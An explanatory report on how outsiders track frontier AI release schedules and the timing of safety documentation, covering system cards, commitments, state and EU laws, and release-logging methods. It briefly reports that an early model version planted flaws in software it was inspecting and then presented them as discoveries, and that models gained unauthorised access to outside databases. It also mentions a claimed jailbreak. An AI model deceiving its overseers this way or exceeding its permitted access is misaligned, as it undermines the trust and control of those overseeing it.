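# Tracking how often frontier AI developers release models and how promptly they publish safety documentation

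## Model releases, safety documents and the groups that track them

Frontier AI developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When they release a major model, they usually publish a safety document called a system card or model card. It covers what the model can do, how they tested it for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they put around it. People outside the company have little other information about these things. Since 2024, several organisations and at least one individual have kept public records of what developers promise, what they publish about each model and how much testing they report.

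### From training to release

During training, a developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, and can test any of them, so safety testing often starts before training ends. Training can also be interrupted. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI paused some of the model's training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI used the pause to harden its training infrastructure.

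OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, that could block internal use. After these evaluations, OpenAI deployed Astra on a restricted basis, then made it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. On 3 September OpenAI published the card and released the model to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT customers were to get access within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

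Outsiders can date only the last part of this sequence. The announcement and press coverage show the day of first outside access and the approximate day of wider access. OpenAI describes training and internal deployment in the card but does not give dates for them.

Anthropic disclosed more about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In the system card, Anthropic states that an early version became available internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review. The company released the model to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work in April, at least five weeks after internal use began. Government bodies and other external groups also tested the model. Anthropic briefly describes their work in the card and lists the risk areas they tested, but doesn't give dates.

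Mythos Preview remained available only to those partners. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a new model of the same class, to the general public, with added safeguards that pass requests on risky topics to a weaker model. Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5 and then restored it. A model's release date is the first day people outside the company can use it, but these cases suggest that the date means little without the type of access (selected users, preview or general).

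### What a system card is

The model card format goes back to Mitchell and colleagues' *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented at a conference in January 2019. They wanted people choosing between models to be able to compare them on ethics, inclusion and fairness as well as on the usual performance scores. Their template had nine sections. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists several, including basic details such as version and release date, training and evaluation data, and ethical considerations. The 2018 paper's two worked examples covered a system that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Model cards were meant to be brief, a page or two long according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). The main requirement was that developers report results separately for different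 groups of people.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, runs to more than 300 pages. A few pages still cover bias, but far more cover topics that did not arise for early models such as smile detectors: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and whether the model can tell that it is being tested. Early model cards helped buyers decide whether a classifier suited a task, and developers now also use the cards to argue that a release is acceptably safe. Anthropic's own policy requires this in some cases. When a new model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the company must publish a discussion of how that model changes its standing assessment of risk.

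Some developers split their safety information across several documents. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google describes model cards as a source of "essential information" and promises a detailed technical report once per model family. For a later model, it published a separate document on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Someone who finds only the model card may therefore underestimate how much Google has disclosed, although the card may also be all that Google has published so far.

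Developers also change cards after publishing them. On 25 June, sixteen days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected the card's executive summary to describe alignment risk as "very low" instead of "low". OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark nineteen days after release, and on the same day added an appendix about two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both companies keep a public change log. If a developer does not keep one, later readers need a saved copy to see what was public on release day.

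### Dangerous capability evaluations and safety frameworks

Trackers care most about the parts of a card that report dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Some are automated sets of questions or tasks. In others, experts probe the model by hand, or researchers compare how far people get on a task with and without the model's help. To test Mythos 5 on virus design, Anthropic had it predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic found that models of this class did better than specialised protein models. This skill would be useful to gene therapists, but it might also be useful to someone trying to design a dangerous virus.

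A low score on such a test can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. Bringing out an ability through tools, prompting or extra training is called elicitation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may still have the harmful capability, and that somebody may later discover a prompt that gets past the refusal. Developers therefore often run these tests on a version of the model that does not refuse.

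A developer's response to the results depends on its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish such a framework by the next summit, in France. Four more have joined since. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds and nine specify when or how often evaluations must take place, but only seven include an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities.

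OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before release when a model reaches its "High" level, and during development as well when a model reaches its "Critical" level. OpenAI itself judged that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, so the rules also covered its own staff's use of the model. Laws in California and the European Union now add duties, but developers still write much of the standard by which outsiders can assess them.

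### Why outsiders keep track

Competition rewards fast releases, and critics fear that developers cut back on testing as a result. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern of several companies setting aside safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. A developer in a hurry can shorten its tests, run fewer of them or skip the inconvenient ones.

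The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much testing time matters. A team ran roughly a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead with internal use. The most worrying behaviour was discovered only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic partly blames the short window, which it thinks encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. It also says that very long working sessions are hard to imitate in its automated tests, and that many of the worst behaviours are rare.

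A short test can miss a behaviour simply because it is rare. Early versions of the model sometimes planted a flaw in software they were supposed to inspect, then presented it as a discovery. In Anthropic's monitoring, clearly dishonest behaviour of this kind appeared in less than 0.0002% of completions, or fewer than one in 500,000. A test that drew 50,000 completions from the same sort of work would have had at most about a one in ten chance of catching even one case. More computing power can enlarge the sample but cannot easily reproduce the variety of real use, which takes time to build up. This does not prove that Anthropic released the model too early. The review governed internal use, and the weeks of monitoring that followed found the problems before any partner release.

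Another concern is that some safety documents come out after people have started using the model. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, as its most capable model yet, without a safety report. Google may well have tested the model thoroughly, but people were already using it and nobody outside the company could check what it had tested for or found.

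Developers reply that many releases differ too little from their predecessors to need a full round of tests or a full report. Most of the earlier results should still apply, they argue, so the company can concentrate on what has changed. In 2025, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the model's safety measures as largely the same as those for the two previous models. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for known limitations and acceptable use.

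The argument is sound but limited, and several safety frameworks allow for it. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force until February 2026, a model needed a comprehensive assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had received one. That meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The six-month limit accounts for the way small changes add up.

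Developers decide which updates count as small, and that can be hard to judge. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models. The new version scored 84.6% on a benchmark of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that the company had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that users probably had an unannounced new model for those seven days. Even if that inference is wrong, the jump in the score makes it hard to call the update minor.

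### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Complaints that a company is rushing its models can refer to any of four things.

| Quantity | What it measures | How outsiders know it |
|---|---|---|
| Release interval | Days between one release by a developer and its next | Calculated from public dates, once there is a rule for which releases count |
| Documentation lag | Days from a model's release to the publication of its system card or equivalent | Calculated from public dates |
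| Evaluation depth | How thorough the reported tests are: what the testers covered, on which version, with what elicitation and baselines, and who they were | Judged from the published documents, which may omit tests |
| Testing time | Calendar time spent on safety tests of the model, or a version close to it, before release | Usually inferred, because developers seldom publish the dates |

The release interval is the easiest measure to obtain and also the easiest to misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, 84 days after the card for Fable 5. If each card came out on release day, and only that line of models is counted, the release interval is 84 days. This does not show that Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 for at most 84 days, because work on successive models can overlap. A company that tests snapshots during training may begin testing the next model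 before it has released the current one. An 84-day interval is therefore compatible with either two weeks or five months of testing.

A short documentation lag doesn't prove that a model was well tested. OpenAI published Astra's card on the day of release, a lag of zero, but a company could do the same with a card that reported almost nothing, while one that publishes late may have tested for months.

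Even a deep assessment can take little calendar time. Anthropic put many hundreds of hours of expert time into the full alignment assessment of Mythos Preview. Twenty people could supply 800 hours in one working week, or three people could spread them over a couple of months, and the two schedules would give very different chances of noticing something that emerges only with use.

### The trackers

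In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) launched a website that scored developers on their safety measures. He ran it alone and without funding, and stopped maintaining it in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade nine companies on six areas of safety practice. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs two trackers. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker (The Midas Project, 2025) assesses whether companies have done what they promised at the 2024 summit, and its Watchtower dashboard logs changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the safety frameworks that companies have published but does not grade them.

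## Establishing what had to be published and by when

A safety document can be late only if it had a due date. That date could come from the commitments companies made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, from laws in California, New York and Illinois, or from the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice. Developers also write reporting clauses into their own safety frameworks. Of the public rules, only the state laws set a deadline for publishing information about a particular model's risks, and two of the three do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

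### The voluntary commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised to publish reports, including the safety evaluations they had carried out, for "all new significant model public releases within scope", but set no deadline. The promise covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so a company could now argue that newer laws have replaced them.

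The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* set only one firm deadline, which required signatories' safety frameworks by the French summit in February 2025. For individual models, the companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also affirmed a list of best practices that includes reporting publicly on a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, but with no deadline for doing so. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, though they should still share it with trusted parties such as their home governments.

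A tracker can therefore use the Seoul commitments to check whether a company had a framework by February 2025, but not to judge whether a system card was late. Neither set of commitments carries a penalty. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in March 2025, none of the laws described below applied yet, so critics could only cite the company's promises.

### California's SB 53

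California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year are classed as "large" and have further duties.

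A developer must publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with, deploying" any new or "substantially modified" frontier model. A system card can serve as the report. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part and what else they did to follow their own frameworks. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model that no human is meaningfully supervising, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

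The due date depends on the meaning of "deploy", which covers letting anyone outside the company use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Company labels such as "preview" and "general availability" make no difference. Access that is primarily for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a developer can send a model to an outside testing group without deploying it. A limited release to partners who use the model for practical work, like Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview for defensive cybersecurity, probably does count.

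The law has no comparable definition of "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. Companies therefore write part of the rule that binds them, although they can face a penalty for breaking their own framework. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents the whole law as designed this way. In its account, legislators trusted companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to devise risk management practices and disclose the evidence, and gave public bodies powers to check the companies' claims.

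A separate duty covers models used only inside a company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot obtain these summaries, even through a records request. An analysis written for the California Legislature lists this confidentiality among the bill's amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

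That maximum applies to each violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a report but faces no civil penalty under that clause if it doesn't. The coverage may also change, since the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law binds.

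### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original provisions, so the 2025 text no longer states the duties correctly. The current version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law almost word for word on the timing of reports, the meaning of "deploy" and the thresholds for computing power and revenue.

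Where New York's law differs from California's, it is mostly stricter. A second or later violation can cost a developer up to $3 million. California lets developers report on internal use less often than every three months if they give written notice, but in New York they need the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can also make rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so deadlines could tighten without a new statute.

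Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no later date in its clause on transparency reports, so they appear to be due from the start of 2027. If so, for a year Illinois will require large developers to summarise assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require them to have. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires such a framework.

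Illinois adds two requirements that would help trackers. Large developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to judge whether they have substantially complied with the section of the law that contains the reporting deadline. They must publish the auditor's report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. This should give outsiders an independent check on whether safety reports came out on time.

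### The European Union

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk, a threshold one-tenth of that used by the American states. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice or by using another adequate method. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

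BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a company that signs the Code must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the Code, provides for public summaries of these reports only "as necessary". Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether a company filed on time, and a missing public document is weak evidence that it missed the deadline.

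The EU also distinguishes new models from updates differently. Commission guidelines, which METR quotes, date a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. Anything the company later builds from that run is the same model, whatever its version number. According to an account of the Code by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company must still go through the risk management process before a significant update, as well as before a first release.

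Under METR's template, a developer also repeats the full assessment of its most capable model on the EU market at least every six months. Exceptions apply if nothing relevant about the model has changed, if a more capable model will arrive within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Fast release schedules weaken this rule, because a company that always replaced its best model as quickly as Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 would seldom reach the six-month mark.

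| Source | Status, December 2026 | Who is bound | Trigger | Who receives the document | When it is due | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Voluntary | Companies that joined | Significant new public release | Public | No date | None |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Signatories | Framework: the pledge itself; model information: none stated | Public, with exceptions | Framework by February 2025; model information has no date | None |
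| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | New or substantially modified frontier model | Public; internal-use summaries go to the state | At or before deployment; internal-use summaries about every three months | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
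| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus published audits | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, through the Code | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers of models with systemic risk that sign the Code | New model or material change | AI Office; public summary only if necessary | Before the model goes on the market | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

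### What developers' own frameworks add

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to the California law and the EU Code. It exists alongside the older Preparedness Framework, which contains the "High" and "Critical" levels. The newer framework commits OpenAI to recording its risk assessments in a Model Report and publishing details in a system card or other reporting "when a model launches". It does not define a launch, so it is unclear whether a preview counts.

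The rules on updates are looser. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Its examples of such grounds are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI will complete a new risk assessment before the update, but it sets no deadline in days.

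OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Its exceptions resemble those in METR's template, but one is broader. METR's version applies only if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies, and available tools and settings have all stayed the same, while OpenAI's applies if capabilities "have not materially changed". A model that gained powerful new tools but no new capabilities could therefore fall within OpenAI's exception, although the clause on integrations might still require an update.

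Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which also governs Google DeepMind's models, gives more detail on when to test than on when to publish. Google carries out a "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, to measure how close the model is to the capability levels that Google has linked to severe or significant harm. A later version needs a new assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or materially better performance, and only if Google believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

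To apply this test, Google checks versions of the model at the end of each round of post-training. It looks at their origin, size and benchmark scores, and may run lighter versions of its dangerous capability evaluations. The second condition gives the company considerable discretion. Google could release a version that is far better at mathematics without a full assessment if it judges that the version is still well short of every dangerous level. Google can also skip the assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as access for a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk.

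The framework's section on disclosure mainly concerns governments. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. This procedure is for emergencies and sets no deadline for publishing an ordinary model card.

### A worked example

Suppose a large American developer builds a much improved version of an existing model from the same pre-training run. On 1 March 2027 it gives the new version to ten outside groups for safety testing. On 15 March it opens a "preview" to paying customers worldwide, including in New York, Illinois and the EU. On 26 April it announces general availability and publishes a system card.

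| Rule | What the developer owes | Day |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | A public report, if the model is within scope | None fixed |
| Seoul commitments | A risk assessment, then public information | Assessment before 15 March; no day for the information |
| California, New York and Illinois | A public transparency report, if the version is substantially modified | 15 March at the latest |
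| EU Code | A new risk assessment and an updated Model Report for the AI Office | Assessment before 15 March |
| OpenAI's framework, if it applied | A system card or similar document | 15 March, if a preview is a launch |
| Google's framework, if it applied | A new capability assessment, if the version meets both conditions | Before 15 March; no day for publication |

Under the state laws, the card is 42 days late, even though the company published it on the day of the model's official launch. The tests that began on 1 March did not trigger the deadline, because the groups received the model to evaluate it. If some of them had received it mainly for their own work, the card would have been due on 1 March. Keeping the preview out of the EU would postpone the European duty until customers there gained access, but would not change the deadline under the state laws.

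The company's best defence would be that the version was not substantially modified. That would be hard to argue for a model it advertised as much improved, but under a framework like Google's it could accept that performance had risen sharply and still maintain that its earlier safety case held. SB 53 does not settle whether that reasoning excuses a developer from publishing a new report. Before calling the card late, a tracker would need to read the version of the company's framework in force on 15 March and compare its test for modifications with the company's claims about the model.

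### Whether release should be the trigger

Some people who work on AI safety think tying disclosure to release is a mistake, even when companies meet the deadline. They worry first about the quality of the work, because companies are already rushing when they release a model, and anything that could delay the release comes under heavy pressure to be finished on time. A new requirement at that point is likely to produce a hurried document and waste safety researchers' time in the final days before release.

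They also think that most of the danger probably comes from models in use inside the company. By release day, staff may have been using a model for weeks, and someone could already have stolen it. Rules tied to release may encourage companies to act as though the risk begins at release. Such rules also miss any model that a company never releases, which would matter most if its internal models were far ahead of its public ones. Burdensome release requirements could also persuade a company to keep its best models internal.

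Mythos Preview supports part of the case for tying publication to internal use. Its most worrying behaviour emerged during weeks of internal use, when a rule tied to release would have required no public document. But Anthropic found that behaviour before release, so it could describe it in the system card. A report due on the first day of internal use would have relied on the 24-hour review, which missed the behaviour.

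The critics would rather have companies publish a report every quarter. Another option is to set a deadline perhaps a month after release. Either could include a rule for unreleased models. If a model were clearly more capable than anything the company had released, and staff had used it for longer than a set period, the next quarterly report would have to cover it. To limit the burden, the rule could apply only above a certain level of capability and allow a delay of a few months. Others would audit the company as a whole, checking whether it has sound policies for testing and disclosure and follows them. The Illinois audits will do some of this.

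Few of these critics want the duty to begin at internal deployment. That would make the rush worse, and companies would resist disclosing products they had not announced. The critics accept that a report on one model will often serve as evidence about the next. This works if progress is steady and safeguards have some margin, ideally enough to cover the models a company might train in the following six months. If progress speeds up, the margin shrinks and reports have to come more often. GovAI's account of the year since SB 53 passed describes models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases, which suggests that a six-month margin may already be hard to maintain.

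There are still good reasons to keep release as a trigger. Companies already test models and publish cards at that point, so legislators can build on an existing practice, and critics concede that another routine might be too hard to establish. A document due at release reaches users when they start relying on the model. Under a quarterly rule, a model released just after one report could go about 90 days without documentation, and its successor might be out by then. A release deadline also gives developers a strong reason to finish the report, since they cannot lawfully launch without it.

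Outsiders can also check a release-day deadline, because they can see when a model becomes available. They can rarely see when staff begin using it, so a deadline based on internal use would depend on the company's own account. Outsiders could check the critics' other proposals too, since a month after release is as easy to calculate as release day and anyone can see whether a quarterly report has appeared.

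The state laws already combine the two approaches by requiring a public report at release and a summary of internal risks roughly every quarter. The summaries are confidential, so the public learns nothing from them about the models that worry critics most. Publishing redacted versions would address much of the critics' objection while keeping the release-day report.

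## Logging releases and calculating the interval between them

Trackers start with a log of release dates, which they use to judge whether a system card was late and to calculate the interval between releases. Each interval is the difference between two dates, but two careful people can get answers a month apart for the same model if they disagree about which releases or kinds of access to count.

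### What to record

A useful log has one row for each version of a model.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact identifier that customers use, as well as the brand name |
| Announcement | The day the developer announced the model |
| First outside access | The first day anyone outside the company could use it |
| General availability | The day ordinary customers could use it, or the narrowest range of dates the evidence supports |
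| Kind of access | Selected users, preview or general; through an app or for software developers |
| Region | A separate date for each market |
| Predecessor | The model it follows, and the reason for choosing that one |
| Status changes | Any suspension, restoration or withdrawal |
| Source and archived copy | The developer's own page, with a saved copy and the date of saving |

Announcement, first access and general availability need separate fields because even a developer's own changelog may not distinguish them. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which covers its application programming interface (API, the service through which software developers use its models), dates GPT-6 Astra's release to 3 September. But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the release that day was limited and that API customers would get the model "in the coming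 days". The following week, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* described the model as available in the API. The changelog date is therefore right for first access and probably a few days early for general availability.

The label can also depend on where a customer buys the model. Google (2026) made Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, a text-to-speech model, generally available through its Gemini API on 22 September. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the same model on the company's cloud platform for businesses as a preview from 28 September and as generally available from 26 October. Someone who checked only the cloud platform would date general availability 34 days late.

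Archived copies matter because companies edit old entries. OpenAI's changelog entry for 7 August lists two models for approved security researchers. Their identifiers begin with "daybreak" in an earlier copy and "gpt-daybreak" in the later one, with no note of the change. This edit was harmless, but a company could also change a date without noting it. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) keeps a running list of changes to Google's Gemini API documentation.

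Existing databases save work but need checking. One table from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, has separate fields for a version's release date, publication date and accessibility. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that the group searches for new models weekly and generally adds major ones within two weeks, so the latest release may be missing. Dates can also be slightly off. Epoch AI dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, six days after Google announced it.

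### Which models count

Epoch AI counted models in two ways when it studied whether AI progress had sped up. One set contained models that had each beaten every earlier model, and the other contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. The first set suits a study of how fast the best models improve. Trackers of safety testing have reason to count more widely, because a cheap model that breaks no records may still need tests and a system card.

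Google made Gemini 4 Neon generally available on 18 November 2026, and its release interval could be any of four numbers, depending on the rule used to calculate it.

| Previous release | Date | Days until Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a model built for speed and efficiency | 12 November | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, counted from general availability | 10 November | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, counted from selected-user access | 28 October | 21 |
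| Gemini 4 Argon, if neither Hydrogen nor Carbon counts | 13 October | 36 |

Three of these dates come from Google Cloud's notes, which have no entry for the October release of Carbon to selected users. The October date comes from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon first on its index while only selected users had access. Those users may have had access before 28 October, in which case the 21-day interval is too short. Google released Neon six days after its previous model and 36 days after Argon, so a critic and Google could cite different intervals and both be accurate.

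Leaving out previews would make the log worse. In March 2026 Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro while it was still a preview and redirected its users to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still had "preview" in its identifier in November. If the log counted only generally available models, it would show no release in Google's Pro tier or above in 2026 until Argon in October, although developers had been building products on 3.1 Pro since February.

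Releases to selected users are harder to log. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners in early April, but its *Release notes* (2026) do not list the model. If the log includes Mythos Preview, the interval before Claude Fable 5 is about two months, measured from a model of the same class. If the log leaves it out, the interval is 12 days, measured from Claude Opus 4.8, the best model then open to ordinary customers. The best practice is to log such releases and calculate the interval with and without them.

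Counting "flagships only" requires a definition of a flagship. Anthropic sells its Opus models as the tier below Fable. But in the benchmark results on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 on nearly every test where both have scores. A rule based on product tiers excludes Opus 5.5, but one based on performance would probably include it.

Reasoning modes raise a similar problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro as separate models, but with GPT-5.6 it made Pro a mode of the main model. Someone counting names would see one fewer release, even if customers could do the same things. Epoch sensibly gives each reasoning setting its own entry and links it to the underlying model. A tracker can do the same and count the model once, unless the developer has changed the mode substantially since the model came out. Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think should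 get its own row by that test.

A model name can also stay in use after the model behind it changes. On 8 October Google began sending all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces a notice that requests for Argon will go to Carbon from 15 December. OpenAI's identifier "chat-latest" points to the current model in ChatGPT, and between May and October OpenAI made five changelog entries for new versions behind it. An unnamed new version may count as a new release, unlike a redirection to an existing model, but outsiders usually cannot tell how different it is. The log should record both kinds of change, because a customer may be using a model that the system card for the old name does not describe.

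Suspensions also complicate the count. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access on 12 June. According to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the US government had ordered Fable 5 and Mythos offline worldwide over a claimed jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July and released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Counting the return as a release would split one interval of 84 days into two of 22 and 62. It makes more sense to record 84 days and note that customers had no access for 19 of them. However, if a developer changes a model or its safeguards during a suspension, the restored version needs its own row.

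### A worked example from 2026

The following log covers 1 January to 5 November 2026 for all three companies, so that none gets extra weeks. It includes general-purpose language models in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. It excludes models built only for images, speech, robotics, coding or security, and models open only to selected users. Open previews count, and models released on the same day count as one release. A flagship is a model in the highest tier that the company offers to ordinary customers.

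| Developer | Flagships | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (24 April), GPT-5.6 (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | GPT-5.3 Instant (3 March), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17 March), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September), GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October) |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Fable 5.1 (1 September) | Sonnet 4.6 (17 February), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Opus 5 (24 July), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Sonnet 5.5 (28 September), Haiku 5.5 (7 October) |
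| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February), Gemini 4 Argon (13 October) | 3.1 Flash-Lite (3 March), 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (21 July), 3.7 Flash (13 August), 3.8 Flash (2 September) |

The dates come from the companies' changelogs and release notes, except the last three for Anthropic, which are the days the models reached Google Cloud. Anthropic may have launched those models slightly earlier. OpenAI's dates are for its API, and ChatGPT access may have started on a different day.

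| Developer | Flagship intervals, in days | Median, flagships | Median, every model | Days since latest flagship, on 5 November | Days since latest model, on 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50, 76, 56 | 56 | 23 (8 intervals) | 63 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 70, 42, 12, 84 | 56 | 21 (10 intervals) | 65 | 29 |
| Google | 236 | None (1 interval) | 32 (6 intervals) | 23 | 23 |

Counting every model instead of only flagships cuts the median interval between releases by more than half for OpenAI and Anthropic. It changes Google's position much more. Google went almost eight months without a new flagship and looks far slower than its rivals when only flagships are counted, but it kept releasing models in its cheaper Flash tier and is only about ten days slower when those are included.

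A single decision about what to count can also change the median, without any change in how fast the developer worked. Counting Opus 5.5 as a flagship lowers Anthropic's median interval between flagship releases from 56 days to 42, and so does counting the return of Fable 5 as a release.

### Medians, trends and unfinished intervals

The median, the middle value when the intervals are in order, suits these data better than the mean because one long gap can distort the mean. Anthropic's longest gap under the broader rule was 58 days, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that gap had been 158 days, the mean would have risen from about 24 days to 34, while the median would have stayed at 21.

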